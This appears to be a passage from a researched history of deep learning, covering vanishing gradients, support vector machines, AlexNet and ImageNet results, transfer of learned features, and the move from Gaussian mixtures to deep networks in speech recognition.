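Backpropagation works backward from the network's output, multiplying the error signal at each unit by the connection's weight and by the slope of the squashing function. That slope, output × (1 − output), is at most 0.25, which it reaches when the unit's output is 0.5.

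Take the simplest deep network, a chain of eight layers with one unit in each. The signal that reaches the beginning is

signal at the output × (w₁s₁) × (w₂s₂) × … × (w₈s₈)

where each w is a weight and each s is a slope. If every weight is 1 and every slope has its maximum value, the signal shrinks by a factor of 0.25⁸, to about 0.000015 of its original size. If the units have outputs of 0.9 instead, each slope is only 0.09, and about four billionths of the signal remains.

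The training steps shrink by the same factor. When a weight near the output moves by 0.01, a similar weight near the input moves by at most about 0.00000015. The early layers stay close to their random starting values, so the later layers have to use the output of nearly untrained layers. This is called the vanishing gradient problem, where "gradient" means the set of slopes that training follows.

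Larger weights don't reliably stop the signal from shrinking. A weight of 4 would exactly cancel a slope of 0.25, but large weights also tend to push a unit's output close to 0 or 1, where the slope is almost zero. If the weight times the slope exceeds 1, the signal grows instead. At 1.5 per layer, it becomes about 26 times larger over eight layers, and the training steps become far too large.

A real layer has many units, and the procedure adds up the signals from all of them, so the signal shrinks less regularly than in this chain. But researchers typically started with weights that were too small, and Hinton says in his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* (2012) that the gradients "tended to die".

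Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed the problem in his 1991 German-language diploma thesis. In 1994, Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published a related result about recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their own results back in. In training, each step acts like another layer. Speech recognisers of the time took 100 measurements a second, so one second of speech meant 100 layers. Bengio and his colleagues showed that when such a network stores information reliably despite noise, the training signal from earlier steps shrinks exponentially, which makes it very hard for the network to learn what to store.

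The mathematics was sound and was the best technical reason to doubt deep networks. But it applied to particular units with particular weights, and nobody had proved that deep networks in general were untrainable. Later researchers avoided much of the problem by changing both the units and the weights.

Researchers also worried about local minima. Training is like walking downhill in fog, where always stepping downhill can leave you in a small hollow far above the valley floor. According to Liu, Hinton used this argument against backpropagation in the early 1980s and at first thought the method hardly worth investigating. His 2012 course slides still describe the local minima of deep networks as far from the best solution. This worry had less support than the one about vanishing gradients, because the possibility of getting stuck is little evidence of how bad the hollows are or how often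 a network ends up in a bad one.

Overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, was a more practical problem. In Deep Dojo's *Firsthand history of deep learning*, Yann LeCun gives it as a reason large networks were so hard to use. When he arrived at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, in 1988, its collection of about 7,000 handwritten digits seemed huge to him. Even a small network for reading digits can have more than 7,000 weights.

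Digit recognition was the one clear exception to this pessimism. LeCun told Tom Mitchell in the podcast *Machine Learning* that within two months his convolutional networks beat every earlier result on the Bell Labs digits. In 1998 LeCun and his colleagues described a network with seven layers, and at one point the technology read more than 10 percent of the cheques deposited in the United States. Networks with several layers could therefore work, but attempts to use them on larger and more complicated pictures went badly, so it was reasonable to think that digits were an unusually easy case.

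Even enthusiasts were modest about the near future. Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design who championed neural networks, told Wired magazine in 1994, "We're not going to take over the entire world in five years." The interview is in Elon University's collection of old predictions.

### Support vector machines and the 1995 bets

Neural networks also had a strong competitor in the support vector machine, which came from the same Bell Labs group. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, traces it back to 1989, when she compared neural networks with older methods based on similarity. Two years later at Bell Labs, her colleague Bernhard Boser was programming an algorithm by Vladimir Vapnik, and Guyon combined it with what is now called the kernel trick to produce the new method.

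If two kinds of examples are drawn as red and blue dots on a sheet of paper, many different lines may separate them. A support vector machine picks the line with the widest empty strip on either side, so a new dot is less likely to fall on the wrong side. Only the dots at the edges of the strip, called support vectors, affect the choice.

Often no straight line will do, as with "exclusive or". But adding one more measurement, the product x₁x₂, solves that problem, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The kernel trick does the same thing on a vast scale. To compare two pictures a and b, each with 784 pixels, the program can multiply the matching pixels, add up the results and calculate

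(1 + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₇₈₄b₇₈₄)²

This gives the same answer as comparing the pictures on each pixel's value, its square and the product of every two pixels' values, with suitable scaling. There are more than 300,000 such measurements, but the program never has to calculate them individually.

Training a support vector machine has no bad local minima, so two people with the same data and settings get the same result. A theory also related a method's performance on new examples to its flexibility. Vapnik had set out its main ideas in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, which included a test on handwritten zip codes. Neural networks had no comparable theory, and getting good results from them took a lot of skill.

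These advantages helped push neural networks out of machine-learning research in the late 1990s, although companies still used them for jobs such as detecting credit card fraud. Schmidhuber writes in *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) that a history of AI written in the early 2000s would have given support vector machines and similar methods a prominent place.

LeCun thinks it was a mistake to abandon neural networks. In his interview with Mitchell, he says that they performed well and that people dropped them because the theory was unsatisfactory. He has an obvious interest in this version, and it leaves out how much easier the competing method, the support vector machine, was to use. Hinton is more generous. He thinks support vector machines made sense for noisy data with fewer than about 100 measurements per example and a fairly simple pattern. Pictures and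 speech have far more measurements and complicated structure, so a method needs to learn several layers of features, which a support vector machine cannot do.

This argument was difficult to settle in the 1990s. Hinton now says that computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small for neural networks to do well. If so, nobody could have run the experiment that would have shown their advantage. Support vector machines were a sensible choice for the data available in 1998, but it was a guess that they would still be better with hundreds of times more data.

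Two bets from 1995 show how much well-informed people disagreed about big neural networks. Larry Jackel, who headed the Bell Labs group, bet Vapnik that by 2000 people would have a theory of why these networks worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, but added that if he found the theory himself, he would win anyway. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would still use big neural networks like those of 1995. According to Hinton, Jackel lost the first bet and Vapnik lost the second.

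Jackel expected theory to catch up with practice, and Vapnik expected people to stop using neural networks because the theory was lacking. Neither bet was about what turned out to matter most, which was the effect of computers and datasets becoming hundreds of times larger. In a 2015 talk, Vapnik acknowledged that deep learning performed impressively on practical problems, but he still disliked it. He suggested that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who uses brute force, and that deep learning had a flavour of brute force (KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) describes the talk).

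Progress also stalled after 1995 partly because people left. AT&T's 1996 split ended the cheque-reader project and separated LeCun's researchers from the engineers who sold the readers. In Deep Dojo's collection, one researcher recalls having to pressure students to work on neural networks, because they feared that journals and conferences would reject their papers. So few people were working on neural networks that the lack of new results was weak evidence that none were possible.

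### Moravec's paradox

The last reason for caution was that computers could do some things people find hard but couldn't do some things people find easy. In 1961 a program could solve calculus problems at about the level of a good first-year university student, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. But although researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned in 1966 to build a large part of a machine vision system over one summer, 30 years later no program could reliably recognise ordinary objects in ordinary photographs.

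Hans Moravec described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and it became known as Moravec's paradox: making computers match adults at intelligence tests or board games is fairly easy, but making them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving is very hard. In 1979, his own robot cart had crossed a room full of chairs without help, but it took about five hours.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and people do both without knowing how. Abstract reasoning is recent and mostly conscious. A mathematician can therefore describe the steps of a calculation to a programmer, but nobody can give a similar description of how they recognise a face.

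This made gradual progress look likely because the remaining problems seemed to be the hardest ones, and writing down what experts know would not solve them. That observation was correct about the AI of 1990, but it is mainly a reason to expect trouble with hand-written rules. A machine that learns from examples can learn to recognise faces from a large number of labelled faces, without anyone having to explain how they do it.

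Moravec himself thought computers were bad at seeing largely because they were far less powerful than the parts of the brain that do it. He expected cheaper and faster chips to close the gap within a few decades, so he did not conclude that progress would be slow.

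## What changed in computer vision?

Programs with hand-designed features were improving only slowly when AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest by almost ten percentage points. Researchers soon found that a network trained on ImageNet was useful for many other visual tasks.

### The contests before 2012

Before ImageNet, the main contest in computer vision was PASCAL VOC, which ran from 2005 to 2012. It had only 20 categories, such as dogs, bottles and trains, but its detection task was hard because a program had to draw a box around every object as well as name it. Most systems used SIFT or a similar method called HOG. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes progress as slow from 2010 to 2012. Researchers made small gains by combining several systems or by slightly changing methods that already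 worked.

The winning top-5 errors in the first two ImageNet contests were similar, at 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. The comparison is approximate because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between the two contests. In 2012 they changed another 90, and the best entry with hand-designed features had an error of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

### Inside AlexNet

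In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled pictures. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers.

The first layer has 96 filters. Each filter covers a grid of 11 by 11 pixels and has three weights per pixel, or 363 in total. The program places the filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each colour value by its weight and adds up the results. Then it moves the filter four pixels along and repeats this until it has covered the whole picture. A filter that responds to vertical edges can therefore find them anywhere. The layer produces 290,400 outputs from only 34,848 weights. If every output had its own connection to every input, as in the small digit-reading network, the layer would need almost 44 billion weights.

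The full network has eight layers:

| Layer | What it contains | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,000 |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 885,000 |
| 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 664,000 |
| 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 fully connected units | 37.7 million |
| 7 | 4,096 fully connected units | 16.8 million |
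| 8 | 1,000 fully connected units, one per category | 4.1 million |

After layers 1, 2 and 5, the network shrinks its results by keeping only the largest output in each small neighbourhood. The five convolutional layers hold about 4 percent of the roughly 60 million weights, but when Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle layers, top-1 accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points.

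AlexNet's units are called rectified linear units. Such a unit passes on its total input z if z is positive, and otherwise outputs 0:

output = max(0, z)

The slope of this function is 1 for every positive input. When the training signal passes back through a chain of rectified units with positive inputs, their slopes therefore don't shrink it, whereas the slopes of the older squashing function did. The weights can still make the signal grow or shrink, and a unit with a negative input passes nothing back for that picture. To make positive inputs more likely early in training, the Toronto group gave the units in several layers a starting bias of 1.

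In a test on a smaller set of images, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with an older S-shaped function. AlexNet took five to six days to train, so if the same ratio held, each training run with the older units would have taken about a month. Rectified units already existed in 2012, and the paper cites earlier work by Vinod Nair and Hinton.

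The other danger was overfitting, since AlexNet had 50 weights for every training picture. A label chosen from 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000), so the labels together supplied about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. To reduce overfitting, the program trained on random 224-by-224-pixel patches of each picture and on mirror images of those patches, which made about 2,000 slightly different versions of each picture.

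It also used a new technique called dropout. For each training picture, the program switched off each unit in layers 6 and 7 with a probability of one half. Because no unit's output could depend on any particular other unit being on, training favoured features that were useful in many combinations. During testing, all the units were on, so the program halved their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted badly.

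AlexNet was too large for the memory of one GPU, so Krizhevsky split it between two, which exchanged data only at certain layers.

### A lead of ten points

A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2 percent on the 2012 contest pictures. Averaging the predictions of five such networks reduced this to 16.4 percent. Adding two networks that had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures reduced it to 15.3 percent. Sources give either 16.4 or 15.3 percent as the winning figure, depending on whether they include the two networks trained on extra data.

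The runner-up, with an error rate of 26.2 percent, also averaged several classifiers. A single AlexNet would still have won by eight points, so neither averaging nor extra data explains most of the lead. Luck does not explain it either, because the test had 100,000 pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a 99.9 percent confidence interval of 16.0 to 16.8 percent for the error rate of the AlexNet entry without extra data.

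Other convolutional networks trained on GPUs had already won contests. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and his colleagues at a Swiss laboratory won contests in reading Chinese handwriting and recognising German traffic signs. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the research and has an interest in the credit, gives these wins a prominent place in his history of the field. The AlexNet paper cites two of the group's papers and compares its two-GPU design with one of theirs, but it doesn't mention the contests.

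These results had much less effect on computer vision than AlexNet did, probably because of the tasks. People design traffic signs and written characters to be easy to tell apart, and in such contests each one usually fills the picture. A sceptic could treat these tasks as similar to reading handwritten digits, which researchers already knew neural networks could do. AlexNet's result was harder to dismiss because it covered 1,000 kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

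### Why 2013 mattered

The next contest made it unlikely that the 2012 result owed a lot to one unusually skilled team. In 2013, nine of the 18 teams in the classification task had lower error rates than AlexNet's 16.4 percent. One was Andrew Howard, who entered alone as a consultant and got 13.6 percent. The winner, a company called Clarifai, averaged several deep networks and got 11.7 percent.

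Established groups changed methods too. A team from Oxford came third in 2012 with hand-designed features and an error of 27.0 percent. In 2014 it came second with convolutional networks of up to 19 layers and an error of 7.3 percent.

In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer-vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators at about the time of AlexNet, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They write that most vision researchers then believed a system needed careful design by someone who understood the task. After the contest, the field switched to neural networks within a year or two. This is the winners' own account, but *Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018), which is quite critical of deep learning, also describes the vision community as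 fairly sceptical until AlexNet.

Object detection took a little longer to change. The winning system in ImageNet's first detection contest, in 2013, still used hand-designed colour features to find objects and a convolutional network only to rescore the results. At the 2012 contest workshop, researchers had argued about whether AlexNet's success in naming objects would carry over to finding them on the PASCAL VOC benchmark. Girshick and colleagues built R-CNN to answer that question and first described it in November 2013.

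R-CNN starts with an existing method that suggests about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object. It stretches or squashes each region to 227 by 227 pixels and runs it through a network almost identical to AlexNet, which turns it into 4,096 numbers. A separate support vector machine for each category then scores these numbers. If several regions overlap heavily, R-CNN keeps only the one with the highest score.

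PASCAL VOC had only a few thousand training pictures, far too few to train the network's 60 million weights. The researchers therefore trained the network on ImageNet first, then continued training it on the PASCAL pictures. The second stage, called fine-tuning, raised the score by 8 percentage points.

That score is the mean average precision. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. If a 20-by-20 box surrounds a 10-by-10 object, the ratio is 100/400, or 0.25, so the box is wrong. For each category, the scorer goes down the list of boxes, starting with the one the program is most confident about. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all objects that have been found so far. Average precision is the precision averaged over rising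 levels of recall, and the final score is the mean over all 20 categories.

On the 2012 version of PASCAL VOC, R-CNN reached 53.3 percent, according to the revised paper of October 2014. This was more than 30 percent better, in relative terms, than the previous best. On the 2010 version, for which the paper gives full results, it scored 53.7 percent:

| System | Features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | Hand-designed | 33.4% |
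| University of Amsterdam | Hand-designed | 35.1% |
| SegDPM, the previous best | Hand-designed | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | Learned | 53.7% |

The comparison with the Amsterdam system is the most informative, because both systems used the same method to suggest regions. Most of the difference between 35.1 and 53.7 percent therefore comes from what each system did with those regions. The gains over SegDPM varied by category. The score for dogs rose from 40 to 70 percent, while the score for bottles stayed at about 36 percent. ImageNet has more than 100 categories of dog, which may have helped.

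R-CNN was one example of a broader discovery that features learned on ImageNet worked on other tasks. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained their own copy of AlexNet on the contest pictures, froze its weights, and used the outputs of a late layer as features for a simple classifier. With only 30 training pictures per category, this classifier got 86.9 percent right on Caltech-101, an older collection with about 100 kinds of object. The best earlier system, which combined five kinds of hand-designed feature, got 84.3 percent.

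That is a small improvement, and it isn't a like-for-like comparison, since the network had already trained on over a million other pictures. Caltech-101 was also an easy test in some ways. Yuille and Liu point out that a program could identify its fish by the water around them. But Donahue and colleagues' features also beat conventional ones at telling bird species apart and recognising kinds of scene. In March 2014, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues, in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tested features from a different ImageNet network on tasks chosen to be less and less like the one it was trained for. These features beat highly tuned systems on every visual classification task they tried.

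These results changed how people in the field worked. Donahue and colleagues gave away their program and its trained weights, and the program could process about 40 pictures a second on an ordinary computer without a GPU. Someone with a few hundred pictures of birds no longer had to design features for birds or train a large network from scratch. According to Yuille and Liu, deep networks soon brought large improvements in finding edges, locating human joints and estimating depth from a single photograph.

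They also write that the networks of those years often failed on pictures unlike their training data. One detector's average precision on a computer-generated sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewing angle.

### Passing one person's score

The winning ImageNet error kept falling until the classification contest ended in 2017. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the last two are from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026):

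| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

People often compare these numbers with a human error of 5.1 percent. That figure comes almost entirely from Andrej Karpathy, the Stanford student who had written in 2012 that computer vision was "really, really far away". In 2014 he practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 from the contest, choosing five categories for each from a list of 1,000 with example photographs. This took about a minute per picture, or about 25 hours. GoogLeNet had an error of 6.8 percent on the same pictures. A second person, who practised on only 100 pictures and labelled 258, had an error of 12.0 percent.

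In February 2015 a Microsoft group reported an error of 4.94 percent in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the first published result below 5.1 percent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives this distinction to ResNet, which came later that year. But the February result doesn't really show that the network was better than Karpathy. With 1,500 pictures, the standard error of his score is

√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1500) ≈ 0.0057

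or about 0.6 percentage points. His true error rate could easily have been anywhere from 4.0 to 6.2 percent. ResNet's 3.57 percent is clearly below that range.

Even a clear win on this test is weak evidence about sight in general, as the Microsoft group noted. About 37 percent of Karpathy's mistakes came from confusing similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and another 24 percent from not realising that the right category was on the list. Few people would call either a failure to see. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand or an ant on a stem, and Karpathy made no mistakes of that kind. Some of its other errors came from photo filters, sketches and statues, which gave him little or no trouble.

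Untrained people do much worse on the test. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people without special practice had error rates of 11 to 26 percent, with a median of 19. AlexNet beat that median in 2012, and networks beat a trained person three years later. The five were the researchers and their friends, so the median is a rough guide at best. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) later compared many networks with five trained labellers in a more careful, year-long experiment.

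When the contest ended in 2017, two of ImageNet's creators, Li and Deng, used *Where have we been?* to look ahead to harder problems. One of their examples was the joke with the weighing scale that Karpathy had used five years earlier.

### Computer vision in late 2026

The leading models of 2026 take pictures and text together and answer questions about them in words, so they don't need a fixed list of categories. They are very good at this, but still make mistakes on pictures that most people would find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, 316 of which came with a picture. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

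The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The people who tested the questions got 90.8 percent right on the original versions, which made up a quarter of the set. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and a model passed a group only if it answered all four correctly on four tries each. The top five passed 86 percent of the groups on average. This standard is demanding because a model that is right 99 percent of the time on each try has only a 0.99¹⁶ = 85 percent chance of getting 16 in a row.

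An AI model attributed 73 percent of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, and a second model, checking the same failures, attributed 72 percent. The most common visual mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23 percent). Some of this concentration is to be expected, because 58 percent of the questions came with pictures. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the test can't measure how often models misread pictures in everyday use. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which used a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

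On the original questions, the 18 models averaged 98 percent in mathematics and following procedures but 83 percent in vision. People did better in vision, with 84 percent, than in mathematics and following procedures, with 76 percent. Because the people also answered questions that the researchers later dropped, only the order of the subjects can be compared, not the scores. That order fits the pattern Moravec described in 1988, though in a much milder form.

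Extra reasoning time doesn't help much with vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the share of groups it passed fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent in mathematics and procedures, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent in vision. Across all the models, 173 of the 303 counting errors that the researchers examined were near misses, typically off by one.

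## What changed in speech recognition?

Deep learning improved speech recognition about two years before the 2012 ImageNet contest. The change was less visible than in computer vision because researchers kept most of the existing recogniser and replaced one part.

### How a recogniser worked before 2010

From the late 1980s to about 2010, most recognisers started by cutting the recording into short, overlapping frames. A typical frame lasted about 25 milliseconds and a new one began every 10 milliseconds, as Huang, Baker and Reddy explain in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014). The recogniser measured the energy at different frequencies in each frame and condensed these measurements into 13 numbers. It then added how fast each number was changing and how fast that change was changing, which made 39 numbers per frame. Researchers had designed these features to discard details,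 such as pitch, that they thought did little to distinguish words.

A hidden Markov model then described how each speech sound unfolds over time. It divided the sound into three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. At each new frame, the model either stayed in the same state or moved forward, each with its own probability. For a drawn-out vowel, it stayed in the vowel's states longer. The states are "hidden" because the recording doesn't show which state produced which frame.

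The recogniser also had to judge how well a frame fitted each state, and it used Gaussian mixtures for this. A Gaussian is a bell curve, highest at a typical value and lower on both sides. People pronounce the same sound in many ways, so each state had a mixture of several curves:

fit of frame x to a state = c₁N₁(x) + c₂N₂(x) + … + c₄₀N₄₀(x)

Each N is a bell curve in 39 dimensions, and each c is the weight of that curve. A Microsoft system for telephone calls had 9,304 states with 40 curves each. Each curve had 39 centres, 39 widths and one weight, so the system had about 29.4 million numbers to learn from recordings.

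A separate word model estimated how likely each word was after the two words before it. The recogniser then searched for the sentence with the highest value of

P(words) × P(sound, given those words)

Suppose the sound fits "the portable form" three times as well as "the portable phone", but the word model makes "phone" 100 times as likely as "form" in that position. The product favours "phone" by about 33 to 1.

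The number of possible paths through the states grows exponentially with the length of the recording, so no program could try them all. But in a hidden Markov model, the next move depends only on the current state, so the program needs to store only the best path into each state at each frame.

### Slow progress on telephone calls

The standard test for this design was Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations in which people hesitate, correct themselves and run words together. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that a good recogniser got 43 percent of the words wrong in 1995, Cambridge University's got 19.3 percent wrong in 2000, and IBM's winning entry in a 2004 government evaluation got 15.2 percent wrong. Errors therefore fell by about 15 percent a year in the late 1990s and about 6 percent a year from 2000 to 2004. These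 rates are rough because the test recordings changed.

This slowdown led Robert Fortner to declare speech recognition dead in a 2010 essay. In reply, Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* compared his argument to calling aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't fly people to the moon. The comparison is a fair defence of the products, but it doesn't show that accuracy was still improving quickly.

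### Replacing the Gaussian mixtures

In 2009 *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, by Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton at Toronto, used a deep network to score the states instead. The network took in 11 neighbouring frames at once and produced a probability for each possible state of the middle frame. The researchers tested it on TIMIT, a small collection of sentences read aloud, where the task is to identify individual speech sounds. Their best network got 23.0 percent of the sounds wrong, compared with 24.4 percent for the best earlier result they listed.

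This was a small gain on a small test. Hinton and colleagues note that another group made a similar improvement at about the same time by refining the old method. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury's *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* describes the first results as "only slightly superior" to those of the best existing system. But Microsoft researchers found that the two systems had very different patterns of mistakes, which encouraged them to continue.

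The network fitted into the old recogniser with one small conversion. It estimated the probability of a state given the sound, while the search needed the probability of the sound given a state. Dividing by how common the state is gives the right answer, apart from a factor that is the same for every state:

fit of the sound to a state = network's probability for the state / state's share of the training frames

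Suppose the network gives one state a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, but the first accounts for 3 percent of all frames and the second for 1 percent. Dividing each probability by the state's share of frames gives scores of 20 and 30, so the sound fits the second state better.

The hidden Markov model, the word model and the search stayed almost the same. Even the training labels came from the old recogniser, which matched each transcript to its recording and labelled every frame with a state. The network learned to predict those labels. In Microsoft's experiments, a more accurate old recogniser produced better labels and therefore a better network.

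### From 24 hours of speech to 309

In the summer of 2010, George Dahl of the Toronto group worked with Dong Yu and Li Deng at Microsoft on recognising spoken searches from mobile phones. Their main change was to have the network predict states that depended on the neighbouring sounds, as the best older recognisers already did. With 24 hours of training speech, this reduced the share of searches with any mistake from 36.2 to 30.4 percent. Knies reports in *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search* that Yu was too excited to sleep that night and phoned a colleague in China.

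Frank Seide, Gang Li and Yu then applied the same recipe to Switchboard, with 309 hours of speech and a network of seven hidden layers (the layers between input and output). On one set of test calls, the word error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. Hinton and colleagues give a breakdown for a second set:

| What scored the states | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 23.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 26.0% |
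| Network with one hidden layer, 11 frames at a time | 22.4% |
| Network with seven hidden layers, 11 frames at a time | 17.1% |
| The same, after improving the frame labels | 16.4% |
| The same, after also removing the smallest weights | 16.1% |

Most of the gain came from depth. Size alone doesn't explain it, because the networks with one hidden layer had about as many weights as the first seven-layer network, around 45 million. A very large network with a single hidden layer barely beat the Gaussian mixtures, which helps explain why the hybrids of the 1990s had been disappointing.

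Hinton and colleagues suggest several reasons why deep networks did better than the usual mixtures of bell curves. Bell curves describe some patterns inefficiently. Points near the surface of a sphere, for example, need only a few numbers with the right formula but a very large number of simple bell curves. Each curve is also fitted to only a small part of the data, while most of the data help to set each weight in a network. Finally, the network could use neighbouring frames, which overlap and resemble one another, while the mixtures worked best on numbers that varied independently.

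### Results from four research groups

The 2012 joint paper by researchers at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM brought together results on five tasks. The figures are word error rates, except for Bing, where they are the share of sentences with any error:

| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures, same data | Gaussian mixtures, more data | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test | 309 | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) | 18.5% |
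| Switchboard, second test | 309 | 23.6% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) | 16.1% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | – | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | – | 30.4% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | – | 16.0% (far more than 5,870 hours) | 12.3% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | – | 47.6% |

The network made fewer errors than the older system in every comparison, but the gains varied widely. It made about a third fewer errors on Switchboard, 23 percent fewer on Google voice input, 9 percent fewer on YouTube and 7 percent fewer on broadcast news. The two smallest gains were on the tasks where the older system already adjusted itself to each speaker. People most often quote the Switchboard figure, which comes from a comparison with a fairly plain system.

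The Switchboard network matched the strongest older system in the table on one test and did one percentage point better on the other. The older system had learned from more than six times as much speech, adapted to each speaker and processed the recordings several times, while the network used a single pass. This was an impressive result, but it was closer to catching up with the best older systems in one step than to far surpassing them.

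The lead soon grew. By 2013, Seide was reporting over 40 percent fewer errors on Switchboard than the conventional baseline, and called this arguably the largest gain from a single technology in the history of speech recognition.

Some of the field's older expertise also became less useful. Deep networks worked better with simple measurements of the energy at each frequency than with the more refined features that Gaussian mixtures needed. On TIMIT, the simpler input lowered the error rate by 1.7 percentage points. Techniques for adapting to individual speakers, which had taken years to develop, helped deep networks surprisingly little.

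The researchers overestimated one part of their method. They had first trained each layer separately, without labels, to give backpropagation a good starting point. This step had revived interest in deep networks, but on Switchboard it lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. Deng and colleagues explain that training was at first too slow to find out which parts of the method mattered, so many choices were guesses.

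### Into phones before ImageNet

Companies could put the new networks into products quickly because the rest of the recogniser stayed in place. The main obstacle was speed, because a deep network uses nearly all its weights on every frame. One recogniser took 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech. Storing the weights less precisely and using fast processor instructions reduced this to 0.21 seconds, with no loss of accuracy.

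On August 6, 2012, Google announced that the latest version of Android used a neural network to recognise speech. In *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, Vanhoucke (2012) reported over 20 percent fewer errors and said neural networks in speech had been through a "20-year dry-spell". He credited larger collections of speech, faster computers and a better understanding of how to train large networks. He later said the size of the improvement "kind of came as a surprise", as quoted in ETCentric's *Google Improves Voice Recognition with Neural Algorithms* (2013).

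Google's announcement came two months before Krizhevsky presented AlexNet, so anyone who followed speech research already had good evidence that deep learning worked on a large practical problem. The speech work probably drew less attention outside the field because users saw a familiar product that made fewer mistakes, and engineers saw recognisers that still looked much like the old ones.

### Doing without the hidden Markov model

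In 2013 a Toronto group removed the hidden Markov model as well. Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013), in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, used recurrent networks with memory cells, which carry information from one frame to the next. Each cell updates at every frame:

new content = f × old content + i × new input

The network recalculates f and i, which are between 0 and 1, at every frame. When f is close to 1, the cell keeps its content for many frames, and the training signal hardly shrinks as it passes back through the cell. This greatly reduces the vanishing gradient problem.

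The group also no longer needed an older recogniser to label every frame. At each frame, the network output either a speech sound or a blank. For the word "cat", the sequences "k, blank, a, t" and "blank, k, a, t" both give the right sounds. Training raised the total probability of all the sequences that gave the correct transcript, so nobody had to mark where each sound began.

The best network got 17.7 percent of the sounds wrong on TIMIT, down from 23.0 percent in 2009. Depth mattered again, as the error rate for networks with about 3.8 million weights fell from 23.0 percent with one hidden layer to 18.6 percent with three. The researchers ran each experiment only once, on a test with 24 speakers, so small differences between networks mean little. TIMIT also doesn't test whether a system can recognise whole words from a large vocabulary. Google showed that this kind of training worked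 at scale in 2015, when it switched its voice search to recurrent networks that used it (Sak, Senior and colleagues, *Google voice search*, 2015).

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

Error rates on Switchboard kept falling, from about 14 percent to 8.0 percent in 2015 and 5.8 percent in 2016. According to a timeline in Moore's *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, predicted in January 2016 that recognisers would match people within three years. That October, Microsoft claimed that its recogniser had done so.

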